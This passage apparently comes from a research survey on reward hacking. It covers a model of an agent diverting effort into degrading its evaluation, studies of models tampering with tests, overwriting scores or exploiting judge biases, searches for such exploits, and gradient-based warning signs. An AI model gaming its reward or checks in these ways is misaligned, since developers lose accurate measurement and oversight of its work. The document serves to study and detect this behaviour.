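| 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.17 | −0.46 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 1.18 | −0.46 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| 2.00 | −0.35 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.61 |
| 3.00 | −0.29 | 1.38 | 1.27 | 2.06 |

The slope at m = 0 is −1/(2√B), which is negative for every budget, so an analyst who measured it at any level of capability would find that a little influence lowers the score. Yet the best m jumps from 0 to about 0.73 when B reaches 1.174, and honest output falls from 1.08 to 0.67. The total score rises continuously through the jump, but faster afterwards, by about 0.75 per unit of budget instead of 0.46, so a developer watching only the score would see an improvement.

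A policy that changes m itself in small steps from zero does not make this jump at any budget. The jump applies to an agent that compares distant options, or to a policy that can assign a small probability to m = 0.73 and then increase it.

The reward at the distant peak is more informative than the local slope. The best alternative with substantial influence scores 0.050 less than honest work at B = 1.0 and 0.021 less at B = 1.1. Linear extrapolation predicts a tie at about B = 1.17. But the analyst has to know which alternative to score.

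### Wang and Huang's conjectured threshold

Wang and Huang conjecture that such a threshold exists in general. Below a critical capability B*, they expect an agent to put all its resources into production, though it may neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. Above B*, they expect it to put some resources into degrading the evaluation too. They propose that B* is where the marginal benefit of manipulation equals its marginal cost.

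The budget example has the threshold they describe, but their marginal condition does not locate it. At m = 0 the marginal benefit is zero and the marginal cost is positive, so the two are never equal there. For every budget above about 0.89, the marginal benefit and cost are equal at the distant peak and at the valley in front of it. At B = 1, for instance, the condition holds at m = 0.59, although the best m is still 0. Locating the threshold requires comparing the total score at the distant peak with the total score at m = 0.

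Their condition works when influence never has increasing returns. If the second term were 0.4m, marginal benefit and marginal cost at m = 0 would be equal when B = 1.5625, and m would grow gradually from zero above that budget. Wang and Huang's partial argument relies on diminishing returns to production but does not specify the shape of the returns to manipulation. They acknowledge that a complete proof would have to show that the net benefit of manipulation is monotone.

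A further conjecture is that the designer's welfare may fall as capability increases just above the threshold. In the example, honest output drops at the threshold and then rises, regaining its earlier peak only when B reaches about 2.4. If influence had diminishing returns, honest output would never drop. Each further increase in m would then add less reward, so the agent would increase m only if the marginal value of honest work had also fallen, which requires more honest work. This reasoning assumes that influence doesn't change how the agent divides its honest effort among dimensions, but in Wang and Huang's model it can.

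Wang and Huang present another prediction about capability as proven. The number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools an agent has, because pairs of tools interact. If the developers' evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions they measure tends to zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking then becomes more severe without bound.

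The conclusion does not follow from their model. Suppose half of all tool pairs interact and developers measure three dimensions per tool. Let production be √e, the designer's weights be equal, and the distortion index be 3 on measured dimensions and 0.5 on the others. The agent loses about 3% of the ideal total quality with 10 tools, 27% with 40 and 30% with 100, but only 11% with 1,000. When only a tiny fraction of dimensions is measured, the overweighted ones take a small part of the budget, and the agent divides the rest in the designer's proportions. The proof relies on an earlier proposition for the claim that distortion always grows as coverage falls, but that proposition does not establish it.

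### Predicting only the direction

Economists use *monotone comparative statics* to predict which way a choice moves without assuming concavity, differentiability or a unique optimum. In the budget example, the method requires *increasing differences*, meaning that the gain from switching from a smaller m to a larger one increases with B. This condition holds because giving up a fixed amount of honest effort reduces output less when the agent has a larger budget.

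Suppose m = 0.5 is the best choice at some budget, so it scores at least as much as every smaller m. At a larger budget its advantage over each of them is greater, so no smaller m can become the best. As the budget grows, the best m may therefore stay the same, rise gradually or jump to a higher value, but it never falls.

A weaker condition, *single crossing*, is enough. It requires that a larger choice that beats a smaller one at some budget also beat it at every higher budget, though its advantage may shrink. An analyst who evaluates one policy on many prompts should still check for increasing differences, because averaging over prompts preserves increasing differences but not always single crossing.

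A bonus that adds s times some quality q to the reward always satisfies the condition, so a maximiser's expected q never falls as s rises, however many peaks the objective has. The result does not determine what happens to any other quality. A larger budget does not always raise effort on every dimension. It does in Wang and Huang's basic model, where returns diminish on every dimension, but in the budget example honest effort falls from 1.17 to 0.45 at the threshold.

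Even in this small model, greater capability has no single predicted effect on reward hacking, because the direction also depends on which capability improves. If honest output is instead c√(B − m), where c measures skill at honest work, each unit of effort moved into influence (m) reduces honest output more as c rises, so the best m never increases with c. With B = 1.5, the agent's best choice is m = 0.91 at c = 1 and m = 0 at c = 1.25, and its honest output rises from 0.77 to 1.53.

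### Abrupt changes in trained agents

In an early systematic study using small networks, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulators, covering traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the networks' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude. Agents with larger networks earned less true reward on five of the nine proxies, and on four of those the reward fell abruptly as size increased, which they call a *phase transition*.

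In the traffic simulator, smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, and only networks above a certain size stopped it on the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues also observed this exploit. In the insulin task, true reward declined without a sharp transition. In one version of the Atari game, larger networks earned more true reward because they flew better. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends will not catch every case of reward hacking.

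Their evidence supports large differences between neighbouring sizes more strongly than true discontinuities. The benchmark they built from these agents contains between 10 and 23 policies per proxy, so a steep but continuous change could look the same. Network size also differs from the budget B because a larger network can represent policies that a smaller one cannot, and derivatives measured on the smaller network don't describe those policies.

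Size may also matter in language models. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained seven models, including Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on programming problems whose test harness had three deliberate loopholes. They observed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the proxy and how to satisfy it. A model that reasons this way can compare distant options, like the agent in the budget example, but the observation does not establish a threshold size.

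Changing the difficulty of an exploit gives a cleaner experiment because the model stays the same. The Wordle task in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* hides the solution file at six levels of difficulty. The hardest level encrypts the file and buries it in a dense directory tree. The rate of hacking fell as difficulty rose, and two of the five models went from 100% at the easiest level to 0% at all the others. With 30 runs per level, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but the drop is still far too large to predict from a slope measured at the easiest level.

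Harder tasks can have the opposite effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) varied the number of linked steps in a task. Exploits were rare for one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. The researchers interpret the rise as a phase transition in which models go from checking their own work to skipping the check. The rise fits the role of c in the budget example, since honest work yields less reward on a harder task.

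The same reasoning suggests that a more capable model might hack less on a fixed set of tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found such a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models on programming problems, but could not rule out that hacking had merely moved to harder problems. On ambiguous problems, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at higher rates.

Comparisons between released models also confound capability with training. *EvalSafetyGap* cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which developers trained from the same base model with further reinforcement learning. The survey draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such rates.

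Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward during training, which tests the response prediction directly. When they closed some of the loopholes, the models exploited the remaining ones. When they switched to a reward based on the complete tests, visible hacking subsided, but it returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward, possibly because the exploit had remained much more probable than it was originally. A sample of 100 responses would probably miss an exploit whether its probability was one in a thousand or one in a million, but training would amplify the more probable one far sooner. Two models that behave alike in such a sample can therefore respond very differently to the same new reward.

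## Searching for higher-scoring behaviour far from the current model

In the budget example, only the score at the distant peak showed that the agent would jump. Searching for a non-local deviation that scores better than the current behaviour is therefore the direct test of the stationary-point prediction. Finding one refutes the prediction, but a search that finds none is weaker evidence in its favour, with a strength that depends on which behaviours the search covered.

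### The active-set algorithm

Azevedo and Wolff use this kind of search to design contracts whether or not the first-order approach is valid. For a fixed intended effort a₀, their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the cheapest pay schedule that gives the employee the reservation utility and makes a₀ a stationary point.
2. Search all effort levels for the one that gives the employee the most utility under that schedule.
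3. If that level beats a₀ by more than a small tolerance, add the constraint that a₀ must be at least as good, then return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Each new constraint adds a term to the formula for pay. If the search finds a deviation to effort a₁, the schedule becomes

1 / (marginal utility of pay at y) = A + Bℓ(y) + C[1 − f(y|a₁)/f(y|a₀)],

where C is zero or positive. An outcome three times as likely under a₁ as under a₀ makes the bracket −2, so the employer pays less for it. The employer thus discourages the deviation by cutting pay for the outcomes that are most typical of it.

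The same loop nearly solves Mirrlees's counterexample in two rounds. The first search finds the agent's jump to −0.98. Adding a constraint against that action lowers the designer's best b from 1.99 to just above 1. A second search finds that the agent could still gain about 0.0004 by switching to −0.957. This gain is below the algorithm's tolerance of 0.001, so it stops there, almost exactly at the true optimum.

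The algorithm's main limitation is that Azevedo and Wolff cannot guarantee it ends after finitely many rounds. Effort in the example is continuous, so each search can return a slightly different deviation. The algorithm still solved every example in their paper, taking about 3 to 14 milliseconds per run. It often stopped after the first round because the first-order approach is usually valid in those examples.

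The fallback method replaces the continuous ranges of outcomes and efforts with finite grids, such as 201 outcomes and 200 efforts, and imposes all the constraints at once. Describing the contract by the utility it pays makes the problem convex, so a standard solver finds the global optimum, taking 230 to 240 milliseconds. The optimum is guaranteed only on the grid. The computed pay is also unstable for very improbable outcomes, which hardly affect the expected cost.

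For a trained model, step 1 means training until the policy looks stationary, step 2 means searching for responses with a higher proxy reward, and step 3 means changing the reward so that those responses no longer score higher. Step 2 is the hard part because nobody can check every response a language model might write, whereas an employee's effort is a single number whose whole range a computer can scan.

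*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment, and these models have vocabularies of about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Scoring every token finds each model's exact highest-scoring one-token answer, and the rankings differed starkly even between models from the same developer. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so a search over longer responses can cover only part of the space.

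### Sampling many responses

The simplest search is to draw many responses from the model, score them with the proxy and examine the highest-scoring ones. If a response has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability of the response | Chance in 100 samples | Chance in 3,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | nearly 100% | 300 |
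| 0.001 | 9.5% | 95% | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 26% | 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 3 million |

The last column is roughly 3/p. Conversely, if a search finds nothing in n samples, the 95% upper limit on the probability is about 3/n.

Selecting by proxy reward reduces the number of true-reward labels needed, but not the number of samples. In the earlier coding example, tampering scores 3 and a working program scores 1, so after drawing 3,000 programs the analyst needs a true-reward label only for the highest-scoring one. If the proxy is noisy, labelling the top ten or twenty is safer.

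The sample size should also take into account how many responses training will draw. A run of 1,000 updates with 1,000 responses each draws a million. An exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 per response should appear about ten times in that run, even if training did not make it more common. An audit of 3,000 responses has only a 3% chance of containing it.

How the samples are spread over prompts also matters. Suppose an exploit appears in 10% of responses to one prompt in a hundred and never elsewhere, so its overall probability is 0.001. Three thousand responses to a single random prompt have a 99% chance of missing it, while one response to each of 3,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of finding it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities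 grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, so a developer can forecast behaviour that the search was too small to find.

A moderate number of samples is sometimes enough to find answers that score well under the proxy but are wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter model and up to 512 answers per problem, with correctness as the true reward. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, which contains more varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Nearly all the highest-scoring answers on BigBench-Hard were therefore wrong, and a researcher could read a few of them to look for the reason. However, 512 samples reliably find only behaviours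 that occur in at least about 0.6% of answers.

Yu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network's prediction errors were larger on unusual responses, and subtracting these errors from the reward removed most of the decline on GSM8K. Someone running a search could use the same error to choose which high-scoring responses to label first.

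### Asking for the behaviour

When a model can produce a behaviour but rarely does, changing its instructions usually takes less sampling than waiting for the behaviour to appear. For example, an analyst can prompt a coding assistant to hard-code the expected answers. The analyst then scores the resulting program as an answer to the original prompt, because that is how the proxy would score it in training.

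In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared such methods with plain sampling. They generated a billion short responses with a 0.8-billion-parameter model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, to obtain genuine examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. They then measured how well methods that need less compute reproduced those examples. These methods included writing special prompts, steering (adding a vector to the model's internal activations) and fine-tuning the model on genuine examples.

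Prompting needed few inferences but improved little after about 100,000, where one inference means generating or scoring one response. Fine-tuning needed about a million inferences to catch up, because it first has to find genuine examples of the behaviour, and each takes about 1/p samples, where p is the probability that a response shows the behaviour. It then kept improving. No method both needed few inferences and produced responses close to what the unaltered model would write when it showed the behaviour. On a task where the model swore about six times in 100,000 responses, fine-tuning produced plausible swearing after 3.7 million inferences, but steering produced near-gibberish.

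An unfaithful example can still refute a stationary-point prediction. If gibberish scores higher than the policy's current answers, the policy is not at the maximum, regardless of how the analyst found the gibberish. Faithfulness matters when asking whether training would also find that behaviour.

Prompting also fails when the model does not comply with the request. In a harder test, the target behaviour was directly encouraging suicide. The model did this about twice in 10,000 responses without any instruction, but an explicit instruction never raised the rate to the benchmark's 10% minimum.

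### Starting training somewhere else

A search can also repeat the training from different starting points. On the two-peaked curve, gradient ascent from any x above 2 reaches the higher peak at x = 4. If the starting points are spread evenly between 0 and 5, each has a 60% chance of leading there, and three starts all miss it 6.4% of the time. If only 5% of starting points led to the higher peak, a 95% chance of finding it would take 59 starts, each a full training run. Starting from checkpoints saved during one run takes less compute, but they lie along a single path and so may all lead to the same peak.

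Simply training for longer is also a poor way to explore, as Bukharin, Qian and colleagues found in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). They trained a policy on a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. On only about 8% of prompts did the reward model score the policy's response above an ordinary one while a stronger "gold" reward model ranked the two the other way round. The over-trained policy often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

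They did much better by giving a separate policy the task of finding errors. Its reward was

R₁(y) − λR₂(y),

where R₁ is the reward model under test, R₂ is a second reward model and λ is well above 1. The policy received this reward only if R₁ scored the response above the starting policy's average. It therefore learned to write responses that R₁ liked and R₂ disliked. In the same setting, this method succeeded on 99% of prompts.

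The method also worked on leading reward models. Human judges confirmed the reward model's error in 100% of sampled pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation.

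For step 3 of the loop, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each marking an ordinary response as better than an adversarial one, and retrained the model. After two rounds, their search no longer succeeded, and policies could train on the new reward model for about three times as long before reward hacking appeared. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, including 192 for each adversarial run, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

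This search rewards disagreement between R₁ and R₂, so it cannot find errors that both models share. It also compares each response with the starting policy, and a response can beat that policy without improving on the trained one. To test whether the trained policy is at its maximum, the analyst should raise the threshold to that policy's own average score.

### Testing the reward model without a policy

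A search can also look for the reward model's errors directly. The version that takes the least effort uses a fixed set of tests. *HARVE* (2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which pairs good responses with versions altered to exploit a reward model. Eight open reward models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, but results were much worse in some categories. When the altered version had its hedges removed, one model chose correctly only 21% of the time. A fixed set can only find the kinds of error its designers thought to include. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models for familiar biases and found that they still favoured length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also discovered biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards the order of answers.

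Automated searches can generate candidate reward-model errors without researchers specifying them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model read responses with their scores and suggest features that the reward model might favour. Other models rewrote responses to add or remove each feature. The search kept features that raised the reward model's score or that a strong language-model judge disliked, preferring those that met both conditions. It then generated variations on these features and repeated the process.

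Across 20 topics, they submitted 17 candidate biases from seven topics to a final test on new data, which confirmed ten. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words. The search arrived at it indirectly:

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
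| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that accepted only improvements in reward would have dropped them and never reached extra spacing. This search kept them because the judge rated them so poorly, which let it pass through a region of lower reward that would have stopped gradient ascent.

The researchers also tested a broader version of one of the biases by adding subtle false details to answers about fictitious events. This raised the reward by 2.52, although the judge preferred the altered answer only 16% of the time.

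These features are distant only in the sense that the policy may almost never produce them. Adding triple spaces, for example, changes the text very little. Wang and colleagues told the search to avoid features that would require major changes to a response, since such changes make it hard to isolate the cause. The method can therefore find superficial exploits that ordinary sampling would miss, but it is unlikely to find a new strategy such as tampering with a test file.

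*RewardExplainer* (2026) searched only 50 pairs of responses and derived six possible exploits, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from these exploits improved their results on RewardHackBench.

Retraining a reward model to correct a flaw makes another search necessary, because it can change the scores of responses that nobody has checked. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation pressure towards others. In Azevedo and Wolff's algorithm, by contrast, earlier constraints stay in force when the solver adds a new one.

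### What a failed search rules out

The 3/n limit from a failed search applies only to the prompts, model and sampling settings the analyst used. It gives no limit for the same model under a different prompt or after further training.

In experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, a comparison method called StyleAdv rewrote responses in styles such as Shakespearean English and biblical prose. It succeeded on none of 128 prompts, so by the 3/n rule its true success rate was probably below about 2.3%. Their adversarial policy succeeded on 99% of prompts against the same reward model. An analyst who had only the StyleAdv result might have called the reward model robust.

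Learned searches have similar blind spots. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a model trained to write prompts that make other models misbehave. It succeeded 85% of the time on goals like those in its training and 29% of the time on other goals, up from 21% before this training. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports an automated attacker that substantially outperformed human testers at hiding malicious instructions in material that a model reads. The paper still does not conclude that human testers are redundant, since they may find scenarios or kinds of attack that the automated attacker missed.

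An analyst can test what a search is able to find by planting a known bias in the reward. Wang and colleagues built such biases into reward models and checked whether their search recovered them. For a coding assistant, the analyst could add a bonus for some harmless but unusual behaviour, such as naming every variable after a fish, and run the search without mentioning it. If the search misses the planted bonus, its failure to find real exploits is only weak evidence that there are none. If it finds the bonus, that suggests only that it can find exploits of similar rarity and kind.

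### When gradients hide the errors

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the input. By 2018, many defences proposed in computer vision seemed to stop these attacks.

Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on making the gradient uninformative. The errors were still there, and attacks designed to get around the problem could find them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists the three causes that they identified, each of which has a counterpart in reward models:

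- A defence may include a step that is not differentiable, so the gradient is missing or wrong. A test suite with a pass mark does the same to the slope of the reward.
- It may be random, so that each gradient points somewhere different. A language-model judge that samples its verdicts has this property.
- It may pass the input through so many stages that the gradient explodes or vanishes. A vanishing gradient also occurs in a policy that almost never produces the better response.

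After this, researchers no longer accepted a failed gradient attack as sufficient evidence of robustness. They began to compare white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, with black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. White-box attacks have more information, so they should do at least as well. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that black-box success combined with white-box failure strongly indicates that the defence is hiding its gradients.

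This comparison became part of a checklist of five warning signs, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case. A defence can pass the checklist and still fail against a stronger attack or one tailored to that defence.

An analyst of a trained policy can make the same comparison. If the measured gradient is close to zero, but sampling or prompting finds responses with much higher proxy reward, the small gradient is not evidence that the policy is at a maximum. If these searches find nothing better, the next step is to design a search for the particular reward. For a coding assistant, that might mean reading the test harness and writing an exploit by hand.

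### Recording a deviation

A useful record of a deviation contains the prompt, the response and the search that found it. It also contains the proxy reward, the true reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy, which Khalaf and colleagues already track in their definition of reward hacking. Finally, it includes a measure of whether training could plausibly reach the deviation.

The proxy gain is the response's score minus the current policy's average score on the same prompt. The true-reward change is calculated the same way, but with scores from a stronger evaluator, preferably one that wasn't used in the search. Without this second measurement, the analyst cannot distinguish an exploit from a real improvement that training has missed.

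A convenient measure of a behaviour's distance from the reference policy is −log p, where p is the behaviour's probability under that policy. This is the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy of any policy that always shows the behaviour. p should be the probability of the behaviour, not of one exact text, because a specific 200-token program may have a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ even if the model tampers with its tests once in a thousand attempts.

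Suppose searches of the earlier coding assistant find both the familiar tampering and a second exploit, in which the program overwrites its recorded score and earns a proxy reward of 10. The table assumes that training will sample a million responses.

| | Tampers with tests | Overwrites score |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | +2.5 | +9.5 |
| True-reward change | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Probability under the reference policy | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ |
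| Distance, −log p | 6.9 | 20.7 |
| Expected appearances at that probability | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Share of the tilted policy at β = 2 | 8% | 10% |

The last two rows suggest opposite conclusions about the second exploit. It would be slightly more common than tampering at the maximum of the penalised objective, but ordinary training would probably never produce it even once, and so could not reinforce it. Anyone forecasting the behaviour of a model that searches among plans should take the exploit seriously from the start. For a policy trained by gradient ascent, its importance depends on whether something else raises its probability first.

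Training may reach an exploit in stages. If a partial exploit, such as editing a log file, earns a small bonus and makes the model more likely to overwrite its score, training could lead from one to the other, so the analyst should score intermediate behaviours too. Overwriting could also become more likely if a prompt mentions the score file or if the model has learned to reason about its grader.

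The analyst can also test this experimentally by fine-tuning a copy of the model until about 1% of its responses show the deviation, then resuming ordinary training on the copy. If the deviation spreads, the proxy reward is enough to sustain it, and only its rarity had kept it from spreading in the original model. If it dies out over several runs, the training process does not favour it in practice, even though individual examples score well.

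## Reading warning signs from curvature, gradient norms and checkpoints

Resuming training on a copy of the model shows whether an exploit would spread, but the analyst has to find the exploit first. An analyst who knows of no exploit can still check the curvature of the proxy reward, the size of its gradient and the checkpoints saved during training. These can show that a stationary point is not a peak, or that the model's behaviour has started to change quickly.

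### Curvature along a direction

With N parameters, the second derivatives of expected reward form an N × N matrix, the *Hessian* H. For a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody computes it in full. An analyst can compute its product with a chosen direction v from two gradients:

Hv ≈ [gradient at (φ + εv) − gradient at φ] / ε,

where φ stands for the current parameters and ε is a small number. This is a *Hessian-vector product*. If v has length 1, the dot product of v and Hv is the curvature in direction v.

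If the curvature at a stationary point is positive in any permitted direction, the point is not a maximum. In the earlier two-step task with expected reward pq, the curvature at the stationary point p = q = 0 is zero when only p or only q changes, +1 when both rise together, and −1 when one rises and the other falls. A stationary point with both positive and negative curvature is a *saddle*, and moving away from it in the positive-curvature direction increases the expected reward.

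Choosing v at random is a poor way to find the direction of highest curvature in a large model. Suppose the curvature is −1 in 999 directions and +1 in one more. A random direction then has an average curvature of −0.998, so the point looks like a peak. But computing Hv + v cancels the components of v along the 999 negative directions and leaves only the component along the positive one. Real curvatures are less uniform, so the analyst has to repeat the multiplication, rescaling the vector each time, until it settles on the direction with the highest curvature. Each repetition requires about one extra gradient computation.

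Rare exploits are as hard to detect from curvature as from slopes. For the earlier exploit, with a probability of 10⁻⁶ and a reward 9 above the rest, the first and second derivatives of expected reward in its logit are both about 9 × 10⁻⁶. A sampled estimate of either is zero until the exploit appears in the sample.

Even exact curvature at a point describes the curve only near that point. To say anything about points farther away, an analyst needs a limit on how fast the curvature can change. On the two-peaked curve, between x = 0 and x = 5, the curvature changes by at most 192 per unit of x. The curvature of −36 at x = 1 is therefore guaranteed to stay negative for only 36/192, or about 0.19, units, and the higher peak is three units away.

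### Perturbations and lines

An analyst can change the parameters by a finite amount and measure the reward again instead of differentiating. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) applies 32 random perturbations to a policy and defines its *sharpness* as the largest resulting fall in proxy reward. High sharpness means the reward drops steeply nearby. Taking only the largest fall discards any perturbation that raised the reward, so an analyst who also wants to test the stationary-point prediction should keep all 32 values.

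Random perturbations seldom reach a separate peak. Even on the two-peaked curve, 32 normally distributed steps from x = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, have a 2% chance of reaching a score above 37. In a model with a billion parameters, a random step typically moves about 0.00003 of its length along any particular direction, so it would almost never follow a narrow route to a better policy.

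A plot of reward along one line can cover much more distance. The line might follow the gradient, the direction of highest curvature or the difference between two checkpoints. On the two-peaked curve, a plot from x = 1 to x = 5 shows both the valley and the higher peak. Such plots also reveal sudden drops that derivatives miss. If reward rises by 1 per unit up to some limit and then drops by 10, the slope just before the limit is 1 and the curvature is zero, as they would be without the drop.

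A line plot shows reward along only one line, so the choice of direction matters a great deal. A dip between two policies on the plot does not prove that they lie on separate peaks, because a curved path may connect them without any loss of reward.

One informative direction is the change that training has already made to the weights. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the change in each weight matrix and kept only its largest rank-1 component. They added different multiples of this component to the original model. Reasoning performance rose quickly and then levelled off, peaking at about 0.7 times the length of the full change. The plot shows performance on reasoning tests, so it would miss changes in behaviour that those tests don't score.

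### From a flat optimum to an accurate proxy

Curvature ordinarily describes only the proxy reward, but Ackermann and colleagues argue that it also carries information about the true reward, because reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the proxy. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks only when it has a particular format. If the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, a large jump in proxy reward between two similar responses must be an error.

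Their formal version assumes that the true reward of two responses a distance δ apart differs by at most Lδ. A "sharp pair" is a pair within that distance whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. If the policy produces sharp pairs with probability P, the proxy's excess error is at least

2 × [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² × P,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The error here is the Bradley–Terry loss, which measures how badly a reward predicts which of two responses people prefer, and the excess is relative to the true reward. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and 10% sharp pairs, the minimum is 0.013. Guessing at random has a loss of 0.69, so this is a small guaranteed error.

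Under the inequality, sharp pairs imply errors, but a proxy without them can still be wrong. For example, a proxy that gives every response the same score has no sharp pairs, but it cannot distinguish good responses from bad ones.

The other half of the argument connects sharp pairs to the policy's parameters. It assumes a Gaussian policy, which chooses a list of numbers as its average action and adds normal noise with a fixed spread. It also assumes the proxy's slope changes at no more than some rate β as the action changes. Language models instead choose among separate tokens, with no obvious distance between two answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring distance in a model's internal representation, where answers with similar meanings might lie close together.

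Flatness also matters less to the theorem than the paper's summary implies. The proof assumes that parameter changes can move the average action in every direction. So at an exact maximum for a single prompt, the first-order condition means that expected reward has zero slope with respect to the average action. The remaining steps limit the probability of sharp pairs using only β and the noise, whether the maximum is flat or sharp in the parameters. Flatness can therefore help only when the policy has not fully converged or when it trades off several prompts. Both are normal in practice, but the main support for the method comes from its experiments.

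### The gradient norm during training

The *gradient norm* is the length of the gradient, and it is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp. It can still track sharpness during training because sampling noise keeps the policy slightly away from the top, where the gradient norm is roughly the size of the curvature times the distance from the peak. On the two-peaked curve, the gradient norm is about 1.7 at x = 1.05, near the peak at x = 1, and about 3.8 at x = 4.05, near the sharper peak at x = 4.

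Ackermann and colleagues tested the connection by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the true reward. They periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the policy's sharpness and the proxy's error on the policy's responses all fell. This supports the connection, but an alarm triggered by every jump in gradient norm would give a false alarm after each reset.

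In another experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned school mathematics from GSM8K. A judge model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had the correct solution in its prompt, scored the answers. Without any penalty, the smaller model learned to get undeserved high scores by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores kept rising while accuracy peaked early and collapsed. The gradient norm rose at the same time as this reward hacking began, so the experiment does not establish how much advance warning an analyst would get.

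The rare exploit suggests that the warning period can be short. With exact gradients, the exploit contributes 9p(1 − p) to the gradient norm, where p is its current probability.

| Probability of the exploit | Contribution to the gradient norm |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.000009 |
| 0.2% | 0.018 |
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 2.25 |
| 99.8% | 0.018 |

If ordinary training already causes fluctuations of about 0.1 in the gradient norm, the exploit stands out only once its probability passes 1%. From there, as calculated earlier, it takes over in about 12 steps. The norm is the same at probabilities of 0.2% and 99.8%, so the analyst needs the norm's whole history to distinguish a policy that has barely begun to exploit the reward from one that does almost nothing else.

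Ackermann and colleagues also use the gradient norm as a penalty, subtracting a multiple of its square from the reward. Computing the gradient of this penalty requires multiplying the Hessian by the gradient, which they approximate with a second gradient on the same responses. In one setup, this raised the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training against the judge.

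| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The larger model lost almost all its ability to answer correctly when trained without a penalty. Both penalties prevented this, and the model was most accurate with the gradient penalty. The smaller model's results are averages over three runs, but the larger model's come from single runs. The researchers did not tune the strength of the KL penalty for these tasks, and they used a higher learning rate with the gradient penalty, so these settings may explain part of the gap between the two penalties.

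The gradient norm may be an unreliable detector even when the penalty gives good results. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a proxy has a flat but incorrect maximum, their penalty could cause reward hacking and the gradient norm could mislead anyone monitoring it. They did not observe this in their experiments, but a judge that gave full marks to every long answer would have such a maximum, because small changes in wording would not change the score.

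### Straight lines through checkpoints

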